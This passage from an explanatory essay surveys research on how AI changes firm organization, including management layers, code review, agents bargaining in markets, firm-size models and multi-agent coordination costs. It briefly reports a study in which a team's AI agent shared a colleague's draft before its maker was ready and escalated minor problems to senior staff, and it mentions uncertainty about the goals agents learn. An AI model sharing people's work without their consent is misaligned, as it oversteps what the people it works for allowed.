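| Both | 2 | 6 | 24 | 75 | $84 |

The messaging system makes the worker more dependent on the manager. It saves $60 in training but adds $12 in management time, so part of the cost moves up the hierarchy. The manual makes the worker more independent. With both, the worker solves the same problems as before at less than half the cost.

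If each question takes a fraction h of the manager's available time and each worker asks q questions, the span of control is 1/(hq). Faster communication lowers h but leads workers to ask more questions, so its effect on the span is uncertain. When knowledge is easier to acquire, workers ask fewer questions and the span widens.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because consulting the government at home was difficult. Better communication moved those decisions back to the government. Nurses, however, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because medical information is easier to get.

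"The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization" compared American and European manufacturing plants that had different technologies, to test whether easier access to knowledge changes organizations differently than easier communication does. The researchers expected two of the technologies to make knowledge easier to get. Enterprise resource planning software puts a company's orders, stocks and finances in one system that plant managers can consult, and computer-aided design and manufacturing lets production workers solve more problems themselves. The third technology, an internal company network, mainly makes communication easier.

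Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing if their plants had the planning software, and less if they had an internal network. Each difference was just under a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically vary. In plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing, workers had more freedom and plant managers had more people reporting directly to them. Workers also seemed to have less freedom in plants with a network, but that result could have been due to chance.

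Companies that already trusted their plant managers may have been more likely to buy the planning software, so Bloom and colleagues also used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier, SAP, began. European firms nearer the town were more likely to have such software, and their plant managers had more autonomy, though this evidence is statistically weaker. Plants with one technology also often had the other, yet the two had opposite effects on autonomy, which a general tendency for modern firms to delegate more would not explain.

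The effects are modest. If 20 more plants in every hundred adopted the planning software, average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues still considered this rise substantial, because the same change would require a 38 percent increase in the proportion of graduates.

But communication doesn't always centralize decisions. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines software for sharing tasks and messages at 3,017 public companies between 2010 and 2019. Adopters had about 3 percent lower managerial intensity, roughly the weight of managers in the workforce, and were more decentralized. The proposed explanation is that the software reduces people's need for supervision more than it increases managers' capacity to supervise. In the factory, a worker who can easily ask a colleague about warped timber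 doesn't need to ask the boss.

### Did AI remove layers of management?

AI can answer workers' questions and help managers keep track of more people. Both should allow a company to operate with fewer layers of management, which would reduce the control loss that occurs as orders pass from one layer to the next.

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, counted the layers of hierarchy at more than 3,100 American public firms, using the online résumés of seven million employees. They inferred which jobs ranked above others from employees' moves within each firm, then grouped jobs of similar rank into layers. The average firm had ten layers. In a revised version with 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees, the average was six, so the number depends on the data and method.

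Ewens and Giroud test whether AI adoption is linked to fewer layers in 1,491 of the firms, comparing each firm with itself over time and controlling for its size and for changes common to all firms. They measure adoption mainly by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. A rise of five percentage points in that share is associated with about 3 percent fewer layers, or about a third of a layer in a firm with ten. Chance alone would produce a result this strong between 5 and 10 percent of the time. All four of their measures of AI adoption are associated with fewer layers, but Ewens and Giroud call the tests under-powered because a firm's number of layers changes little from year to year. The comparison also does not rule out that some firms hired AI specialists and removed layers as part of the same reorganization.

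Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) provide somewhat stronger evidence of cause in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. They compared workforce changes at non-technology firms between 2010 and 2018. A typical difference between firms in the growth of AI staff (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior employees, and falls of 0.8 points in the share of middle managers and 0.7 points in the share of senior staff. In a firm of 1,000 people, that is about 16 more junior employees and 15 fewer people above them. The results held when they used only the differences in AI hiring that came from the supply of people with AI skills.

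The same growth in AI staff was associated with a fall of 7.2 percentage points in the share of employees without a college education. Junior employees may have needed fewer managers partly because they knew more when they were hired. If so, some of the cost of solving problems moved from managers' salaries to the wages of better-educated staff.

This study ends before generative AI, and the effects are small. More recent reports suggest larger changes but give less evidence about their cause. Fortune's *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (2026) reports, citing the consulting firm Korn Ferry, that about 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. But companies also cut managers to save money when business is bad, and the remaining managers may just have more people to supervise.

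Removing a layer can also lose something useful. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers were more profitable, even though they spent more on overheads. Pharmaceutical companies increased their layers by about 4 percent after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when they faced a difficult new problem and a surge in demand. This fits Garicano's view that managers solve the problems others can't.

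Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, gives a formal reason why some managers may remain. In this model, the share of a manager's time that each worker takes is

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI, γ is how effective it is, and f is a cost floor. The floor stands for important decisions that nobody can cheaply try out first. Suppose each worker takes four hours of a manager's 40-hour week, and one of those hours goes on such decisions. The manager can direct ten workers at first. AI that halves the other three hours raises this to 16, but no amount of AI can raise it above 40. With no floor, there would be no limit. Farach assumes the floor and doesn't measure it, so the model can't tell us how close real companies are to theirs.

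### More code, longer reviews

Software companies record each stage of their work, which makes it easier to see where a cost goes. A programmer submits code in a batch called a pull request. A colleague reviews it and may ask for changes before the company uses it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events in code, task lists and calendars. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton find that plausible because the time firms need for legal approval, security checks and trials varies for reasons that probably have little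 to do with their growth.

They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and agents, which can complete longer tasks with less supervision.

| What the firm produced | Change with assistants | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change |

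All three increases in code with agents are statistically significant, but with assistants only the 9 percent increase is. Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12 percent. Each finished task might have become larger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

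After firms adopted agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Some of the cost of writing software had become verification cost, the cost of finding out whether delegated work was done correctly.

Suppose the furniture company's reviewers used to check 100 pull requests a week, at half an hour each. With agents, the programmers submit 123, and each takes 33 minutes to check. If the reviewers still have only 50 hours, they finish 91, fewer than before. Checking all 123 would take about 68 hours. The company may still save time overall if the agents save more than 18 hours of writing, but only if it moves some of that time to review.

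Chen and Stratton found no clear effect of agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise, so they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of AI tools raised the number of saved changes to code by 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. These effects are larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because they describe people who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton's averages include employees who didn't. Releases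 still rose, so the later stages don't absorb the whole gain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly extra code replaces human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. With a single stage, and equal weight on code C and human effort H, finished output would be

Y = [(C⁻³ + H⁻³)/2]^(−1/3)

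If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. After that, the company can gain only by improving or automating the human stage.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in several online stores had risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

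Some of the cost that moved to later stages is probably avoidable. MIT Sloan describes work held up by manual decisions and quotes Demirer as saying that AI tools can handle steps like these when the steps don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A second signature that a company requires only out of habit would be a good candidate for automation. Checking that the payment page charges customers the right delivery rates is harder to automate when only one employee knows the rates.

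AI can also shift work onto people who never chose to use it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes engineers who have to help colleagues finish incomplete AI-written programs, and volunteers on open-source projects who lose time to poor submissions. A company that measures only its own programmers' output would miss the time those volunteers lose.

### Smaller teams in the same company

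AI might save more if one person could do what used to require a team. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this question at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Several hundred professionals worked on product development problems, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Specialists with AI also drew more evenly on both fields in their proposals, instead of mostly on their own.

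For this task, AI seems to have replaced some of the conversation in which two specialists explain their fields to each other. That conversation is an information cost, and much of it may have disappeared. But the participants only had to produce a proposal. If the technical and commercial departments later carry it out together, they will still need to agree on a budget and a date, and someone who was not in the first conversation may object.

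In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the Wharton School, recounts conversations with executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively. At almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, finishing projects that had taken dozens of people months. These teams also disrupted the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments and set off political fights. Nobody measured the gains or the strain, but the accounts are plausible, because a team that produces ten times as many products also needs legal approval for ten times as many.

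Mollick blames part of the problem on AI tools built for one person at a time. If 10,000 employees each use a powerful AI through a private account, one employee's AI may have no information about another employee's plans. At the furniture company, two employees could each build a customer database in an afternoon instead of a week. The duplicated work would take less time each time, but might happen more often.

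Giving a whole team one AI agent brings other difficulties. In a study Mollick describes, Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but when a colleague asked in passing about someone's poster, it shared the draft before its maker was ready. It also often contacted senior people about minor problems. In Garicano's terms, it asked too high up the hierarchy, using the company's most expensive time.

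Companies also incur a search cost in finding out where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups given this information found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest. Hearing about other firms' experience reduced the search cost, so at least part of it was avoidable.

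## Would AI agents make firms smaller or larger?

AI agents can help a company both buy from outsiders and organize its own work. Like the telephone in Coase's example, they could therefore make firms either smaller or larger.

In the earlier example of Williamson's three cost lines, the cost of governing a transaction was 2 + 3k through the market, 4 + 1.5k through a hybrid and 8 + 0.5k inside a firm, where k is asset specificity. AI agents might reduce the market's fixed cost from 2 to 1 by finding suppliers and drafting contracts, and the firm's fixed cost from 8 to 5 by preparing budgets and checking on departments.

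| What agents change | Market cheapest | Hybrid cheapest | Firm cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to k = 1.33 | 1.33 to 4 | Above 4 |
| Market's fixed cost falls from 2 to 1 | Up to 2 | 2 to 4 | Above 4 |
| Firm's fixed cost falls from 8 to 5 | Up to 1.2 | Never | Above 1.2 |
| Both fixed costs fall | Up to 1.6 | Never | Above 1.6 |
| Market's slope falls from 3 to 1.5 | Up to 6 | Never | Above 6 |

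Whether firms grow or shrink depends on whether the market's costs or the firm's fall more. If the fixed costs of both fall, each takes over some of the hybrid's transactions. This result assumes that the hybrid's own costs stay the same, which is probably unrealistic, since agents could also help run long-term contracts. In the last row, agents write much fuller contracts, which would make it safer to trade over specific assets. Halving the slope of the market's cost curve helps the market far more than halving its fixed cost.

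*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about legal work. Suppose a company needs q jobs of one kind each year and can buy each for a price p. If it does them in-house, it pays c per job plus a fixed F each year to maintain the necessary knowledge and supervision. If p is higher than c, the company should do the work in-house when q is at least F/(p − c).

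If F is $30,000, p is $400 and c is $100, the company should review its own contracts once it has 100 a year. AI that halves F and c lowers the threshold to 43. But if law firms use the same AI and cut their price to $150, the threshold rises to 150. A company with 120 contracts a year would therefore review them itself in the first two cases and hire a law firm in the third.

### Agents that search and bargain

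Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect this to significantly change what firms make and what they buy, but they don't say in which direction. Since these are mostly the costs that Coase thought firms existed to avoid, their argument suggests that firms would buy more and become smaller.

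An agent's time costs little, so it can ask fifty workshops for a quote where a manager would have asked three, and it can negotiate for longer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Some deals that nobody would have bothered to arrange before would become worthwhile.

How well this works depends on how easily people can explain what they want. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to rank them. The furniture company could probably let an agent buy its screws long before it could let one choose a designer.

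Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to create new costs, including congestion. Suppose the furniture company advertises a job and receives 60 applications, each of which takes six minutes to read. If applicants' agents can write tailored letters with almost no effort, applicants save time, but the company may receive 600 applications and need 60 hours to read them instead of six. The company could have its own agent read the letters, but it would learn less from them about who really wants the job, because they took so little effort to write.

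Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences, though many economists expected it to do so by making search easier. Agents could widen these differences by matching each customer to a product more specific to their needs, which leaves fewer close substitutes. Identity is another problem because one person can run many agents that pretend to be different people.

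Some of the remedies restore a cost on purpose, since the cheapest possible transaction isn't always the best one. A social media site might charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents that crawl their pages. A small application fee might save the furniture company most of those 60 hours.

It also matters whose interests an agent serves. Customers can bring their own agent or use one provided by the seller's platform, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to the shoes at a bowling alley. The platform's agent may have better data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform the most. In a published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild adds that large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating with businesses on their sites. Switching costs would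 then stay high even though the technology could lower them. By the earlier distinction, these costs would persist because the platforms had the power to protect them.

Rothschild also objects to judging agents against an all-knowing ideal, since the people they would replace make mistakes too. Demsetz similarly objected to comparing real markets with perfect ones. If an agent picks the wrong supplier one time in ten, that error rate should be compared with the purchasing manager's.

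Cheaper search could make some sellers larger even if they make less of their products in-house. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, expects personal agents to reward good products over good distribution, in a post quoted in *The economics of agents* (Cowen 2026). He leaves open whether the agents will all settle on the same product or spread their purchases to suit different tastes. If they all choose the same bench, its maker will grow, even if it buys every part from outside. The agent business may also become concentrated, because training the underlying models has high fixed costs.

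### Striking a bargain instead of merging

A merger can replace a difficult bargain, as when one owner runs both the cattle and the farm in Coase's example. Government rules can also replace such a bargain. If bargaining became easy enough, there would be less reason to merge or regulate.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent to make such bargains. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma charges diesel lorries a fee to use the family's street. A lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route, then pays or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the fee.

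The essay is mainly about public rules, but the same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose the furniture factory's sawdust bothers the bakery next door. Their agents could agree every morning on when the saws run, so neither business would need to buy the other to settle the matter.

Holdouts are harder to deal with. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, each homeowner gets the same amount. Krier argues that overstating their minimum can only prevent the deal, so homeowners do best to report it truthfully.

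That is true for most of the homeowners, but not for the one whose demand sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. All three must agree, so the common payment must be at least $30,000. The third homeowner can raise it by claiming to need $40,000, and may well do that if the developer looks rich.

Krier also proposes charging people who habitually name very high prices. This would discourage bluffing, but only by making it expensive to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that bargaining can fail assumes that people can refuse without loss, which would no longer be true. The charge would also fall on someone who honestly can't bear to lose the view.

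Krier accepts that some costs would remain even with agents, including those of computing and protecting private data. Somebody would still have to decide who starts with which rights, and courts would have to enforce the deals.

### When many small suppliers can work together

A company that wants AI to do its accounts can build a system, buy a complete product or combine parts from several suppliers. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers used to buy complete products because connecting the parts cost more than the premium the seller charged. If agents can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay mainly for whatever remains hard to connect.

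In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) extend this argument to whole companies. They expect firms in some industries to break up into small specialized suppliers that work through shared technical standards. They disclose that they are founders of a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements.

Their first claim is that a shared standard reduces the number of connections suppliers need. If 20 suppliers' systems all have to work with one another directly, they need 190 connections, and a twenty-first supplier adds 20 more. If every system follows one standard, each supplier connects to it once, so 20 suppliers need 20 connections and a twenty-first adds only one.

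Checking the work is harder to simplify. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers (a separate use of the letter from asset specificity) as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's part by itself. If the company can reuse its tests from one task to the next, γ is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of checking that the parts agree with one another. The share of suppliers whose work must agree is q, and b and d set the size of the two costs.

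Suppose b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5.

| Suppliers in the task | Cost if no parts must agree (q = 0) | Cost if a quarter must agree (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 68 |

Going from four suppliers to 16 doubles the cost in the first case and multiplies it by more than eleven in the second. Klein and Wieczorek say that their hypothesis fails if q grows with the number of suppliers in the system. But by their own formula, large tasks become expensive even if this share stays constant, because the cost then rises with the square of the number of suppliers in the task. The small-supplier model is therefore safest for tasks that involve only a few suppliers or whose parts hardly affect one another.

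They expect it to work for research, marketing drafts and other work that someone can easily review or undo, but not for a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the rest. The furniture company could buy product photographs and advertising copy from different agents, but its stock records, orders and deliveries have to match.

Klein and Wieczorek's argument also depends on knowledge going out of date. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules or tools over many customers, while a firm that does everything itself has to pay for all of it. Where knowledge is stable or equipment is expensive, they think firms may grow instead. They admit that AI also makes it cheaper to manage people inside a firm, which by itself would favour larger firms.

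*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) raises the further problem of who is responsible for the result. If five suppliers' agents prepared the furniture company's tax return and the tax office rejects it, each supplier can blame the other four. A company may prefer to pay one larger supplier that accepts responsibility for the whole return, even when the parts cost less separately.

### Limits that people have and AI may not

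Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect larger firms. People can explain only part of what they know, and they do it slowly, while AI agents can share information almost instantly. Most people would also rather not work, but developers could in principle design agents without that reluctance, so the agents would need less supervision.

A firm that uses agents might also improve as it grows. The agents' work produces data that can make them better, and the firm can copy any improvement to all of them at once. If costs keep falling as output grows, the largest firm has an advantage. Agents that learn one business well may also be able to apply their skills in another, so firms could spread across industries. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model in which lower organizing costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries.

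They also see problems. Developers can't be sure what goals an agent has actually learned, so even an agent designed not to dislike work may not do what the firm wants. Copies of the same agent may also make the same mistakes. If every copy misreads a delivery rule, the company may load its whole fleet wrongly, whereas one clerk's misreading would affect a single lorry.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published reply, Bryan (2025) expects any such change to be slow because companies and laws would have to change first. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a car for the trip to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered more for farming, but they required new implements, mechanics, grain stores and power grids. Thirty years later, most farmers still lacked many of these benefits.

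Bryan's examples also suggest that institutions can slow the growth of markets as much as the growth of firms. Agents could write contracts covering far more events than any human lawyer could, and a car maker might then buy parts it now makes. But Bryan asks "Who is going to sign the 20,000-page contract", and whether someone who can't understand it should be liable for it. This doubt applies to the last row in the table of cost lines, where fuller contracts halve the market's slope.

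An AI agent that decides what a firm buys still needs information from employees whose careers depend on the decision. Some will hide how much time a new machine would save, and others will lobby for the supplier they prefer. Influence costs may therefore remain as long as people work at the firm, even if every manager is an AI agent.

### Better workers or better teamwork?

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, offers the most precise account of how AI could make firms larger. Its model separates competence, which is how well agents do tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as their number grows. The agents may be people or copies of an AI system.

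In their worked example, the output per member of a firm with m members is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the firm's competence and y is its members' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor combines the help members get from their colleagues with the attention those colleagues take up. This factor shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1.

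The best size is the one at which a further member would add as much through the division of labour as it would take away through poorer coordination. In proportion to output, the gain is 1.75/(1 + m)² and the loss is (1 − y)/(1 + m). Setting them equal gives

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

L does not appear in this formula, so doubling everyone's competence doubles output without changing the best size. The last column of the table assumes a competence of 5.

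| Coordination (y) | Best size (m*) | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 28.8 |

Between 0.9 and 0.99, the best size grows more than tenfold, but each member produces only 38 percent more. A small improvement in teamwork could therefore change firm sizes a great deal without making the economy much more productive. Above 1, output per member also grows without limit, and the largest firm can undercut all the others if enough customers want what it makes.

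Competence depends on who is in the team. In the example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The model uses an average that penalizes a weak skill, so anyone working alone has a competence of 1.8, but an equal mix of coders and writers has 5. Six coders produce 5.0 each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI system that scores higher than any of them on an average of the two skills, and a benchmark that tests one worker at a time would not show this.

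Imas and colleagues then add AI that any firm can copy for the price of the computing. There are two markets, a very large one that can absorb any amount of output at the same price and a small one that cannot.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Firms that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Like an average person working alone | About 0.78 | AI-only firms of about seven copies, while human teams survive |
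| Supercompetent | Better than everyone's | About 0.78 | AI-only firms still work best with about seven copies |
| Supercooperative | No better than the best person's | Above 1 | One giant AI firm in the large market, human and mixed firms in the small one |
| Superintelligent | Better than everyone's | Above 1 and better than everyone's | One giant AI firm in the large market, human specialists still at work in the small one |

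Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with a broad range of human abilities. In the example, even minimal AGI lowers wages because copies of it compete with people, but all 14 people keep their jobs.

AI can also make a firm smaller if it is good at tasks but bad at coordinating. Suppose a firm whose staff have a coordination of 0.8, and whose best size is therefore 7.75, replaces half of them with agents whose coordination is 0.6. The average falls to 0.7 and the best size to 4.8. The effect reverses when agents coordinate better than people, because a larger firm gains more from good coordination and so has a reason to use more agents. Firms might therefore shrink for some years and then grow rapidly. Past the threshold they could shrink again, at least in numbers, because fewer agents could supply the whole market.

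According to Imas and colleagues, current agents are still below the threshold. They cite estimates by Ord that an agent team's output grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents adds about 40 to 60 percent. This power is y in their example, so the formula would put the best team size at between two and five agents. The exact figures mean little because Imas and colleagues chose the 1.75 for illustration. The estimates also leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use many agents. Why agents coordinate badly, and why some teams fail so often, is a separate question.

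This model explains why many agents should work together, but not why one company should own or rent them all, so it is not a complete theory of the firm. Grossman and Hart made a similar objection to models of control loss. A thousand well-coordinated agents could belong to fifty companies that share their data under contract. Whether companies would choose this arrangement depends on hold-up and control, which the model doesn't include.

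In the model, each AI copy also counts as a member of the firm, so a company with three employees and 2,000 agents is large, though it would be tiny by the usual measure. Imas and colleagues call their results scenarios and expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity to prevent one firm from taking over everything.

### A floor under managers' time

The cost floor in Farach's model, from the previous section, suggests a middle position. For example, an AI system can draft a newspaper's routine reports, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a contested story, because nobody can easily try out both choices first.

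In the next table, each worker takes a fifth of a manager's time at first, so the manager can direct five workers. The first column shows the amount of AI multiplied by its effectiveness.

| AI | Span with a floor of 0.05 | Span with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 20 |
| 9 | 15.4 | 50 |
| 99 | 19.4 | 500 |

With the floor, the span never passes 20. But the two columns are fairly close at first, so data from the early years of AI adoption might not show which one applies.

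This limits what one manager can do, but a company that needs to direct more people can hire another manager, as Grossman and Hart pointed out. Farach accepts this, writing that if firms can freely add managers, the floor is a cost to them and not a limit on their size. In the example, a company with 1,000 workers needs about 250 managers at first and would always need at least about 53. Without the floor, the number would approach zero. The floor therefore keeps some management in every firm but doesn't determine how large the firm should be.

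Farach assumes the floor without measuring it. The closest evidence for it comes from a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which tests how well AI models choose between alternatives in software and research projects. Average accuracy was 62.3 percent when the evidence needed to choose was already available, and 21.0 percent when it would emerge only after much more work. This shows that such decisions are hard for current models, but not that managers will always have to make them. Training and advice from earlier attempts improved the results. AI may also make it cheap to try several alternatives at once, in which case choosing between them in advance would no longer be part of the floor.

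The floor also has to apply to each worker. If a manager has to make one difficult decision per project, however many people work on it, that decision takes up some of the manager's week but doesn't stop the span from growing.

### What would tell the three views apart?

The number of employees won't settle the question. Imas and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning, which found that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than comparable firms. Suppose the furniture company likewise goes from 40 employees to 30 while its sales stay the same. It might be buying more from outside, using agents to do the same work inside, or running the same departments with fewer managers.

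The company's accounts would help separate these explanations. If agents favour markets, the company should spend a larger share of its revenue on work from other firms, including work that needs specific investments. Klein and Wieczorek add two tests of their version. The engineering time needed to connect one more supplier and the coordination cost per task should both stay about the same as the number of suppliers grows. So far they offer only anecdotes, such as quick connections through a common standard for AI tools.

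If agents favour large firms, we should see companies take over work they used to buy from others and spend more on computing as their payrolls shrink. Imas and colleagues therefore want statistics on firms to count rented computing as well as employees. They also propose measuring how a team's output changes as it adds identical AI copies, each with the same amount of computing. Their argument for a giant firm applies only if doubling the team more than doubles its output. Even then, researchers would need to check whether the agents worked for one company or for several under contract.

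To test for a floor, Farach suggests checking whether the time managers spend on difficult decisions for each worker persists as AI takes over routine work. If it falls from two hours a week to one and then stays there through several generations of better AI, that would be good evidence of a floor. If it keeps falling towards zero, the assumption of a floor is wrong. A floor could exist whichever way the boundary of the firm moves, because even a company that buys most of its work has to make some decisions that it can't cheaply try out first.

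## What does it cost AI agents to coordinate with one another?

One AI agent might take all day to rebuild the furniture company's product catalogue, so the company could give the job to a team of agents. In a common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides the job among worker agents. One worker writes the product descriptions, another fills in sizes and weights, and a third works out delivery charges. The orchestrator then combines their results.

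Even when AI agents are all copies of the same model, each works from its own context, the text that contains its instructions and a record of what it has read and done. Information in one agent's context can reach another agent only through a message or a file that both can open.

A team therefore has costs that a single agent avoids. Agents write and read messages using tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for text. Workers may have to wait for one another or may duplicate work. A summary may omit that garden benches travel on pallets. Somebody also has to check that the parts fit together.

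### The price of a handoff

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the cost of making one agent's knowledge of a task usable by another agent or by a person a contextual transaction cost. For each event in a team's work, Liu adds up six terms:

CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

Here τ is tokens and delay, H is the handoff itself, C is information lost in summarizing, D is drift in meaning, V is checking, and G is the cost of governance, such as controlling what agents may do. The weights w₁ to w₆ set how much each term matters. A team is worthwhile if the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed these costs plus the extra computing and risk.

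Suppose the orchestrator sends the delivery worker a short summary of the company's delivery rules. Writing and reading the summary costs 5 cents. There is a 1 in 50 chance that it omits a rule and causes a $20 mistake, which adds 40 cents on average. Checking the result costs another 30 cents, for a total of 75 cents. Sending the full rules would cost 15 cents but cut the chance of a mistake to 1 in 200, which adds only 10 cents on average, so the total would fall to 55 cents. A team can therefore reduce its coordination costs by sending more text.

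The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the terms overlap. For example, an agent that rereads a file to clear up a misunderstanding also uses tokens. Nearly all of the terms are information costs, because agents that work for the same user have little to bargain over.

Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and ran real agents on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, or discussions among agents that made the same errors. Arrangements that kept a shared record of the task did better.

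### Twice the tokens in half the time

According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time.

Let λ be the exponent in Ord's estimates from the previous section, so that n agents do n^λ times as much useful work per hour as one agent. They finish the same job in 1/n^λ of the time and use n^(1 − λ) times as many tokens. If nothing were wasted, λ would be 1, but Ord's result for four agents implies about 0.5. The table applies that value to a job that takes one agent 16 hours and $100 of tokens.

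| Agents | Hours | Cost of tokens | Extra cost per hour saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $100 | |
| 4 | 8 | $200 | $12.50 |
| 16 | 4 | $400 | $50 |
| 64 | 2 | $800 | $200 |

The company should use four agents instead of one if an hour's delay costs it more than $12.50, but it should use 64 only if an hour's delay costs more than $200.

On some jobs, a team uses fewer tokens than a single agent, because an agent normally processes its whole context again at every step. Suppose the company wants the delivery terms from 100 supplier contracts of 10,000 tokens each. If one agent reads them in turn and keeps them all in its context, it processes 10,000 tokens for the first, 20,000 for the second and so on, about 50 million in total. If 100 workers read one contract each, together they process only a million tokens, plus their short reports.

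Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, reports a test of this kind in which a team of agents used 5.6 million tokens, while a single agent was projected to use 300 million. The comparison is rough because the team used a different model and Doubleword projected the single agent's total from a run that had covered about 7 percent of the material. A single agent could also save tokens by taking notes and clearing its context. Other teams use more tokens than a single agent would. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, written when GPT-5 Pro was current, reports that the research tool Claude Research used 3.75 times as many.

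Even a very large coordination overhead can be worthwhile. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). On average, each agent produced 13 million tokens and sent a message every 20 minutes.

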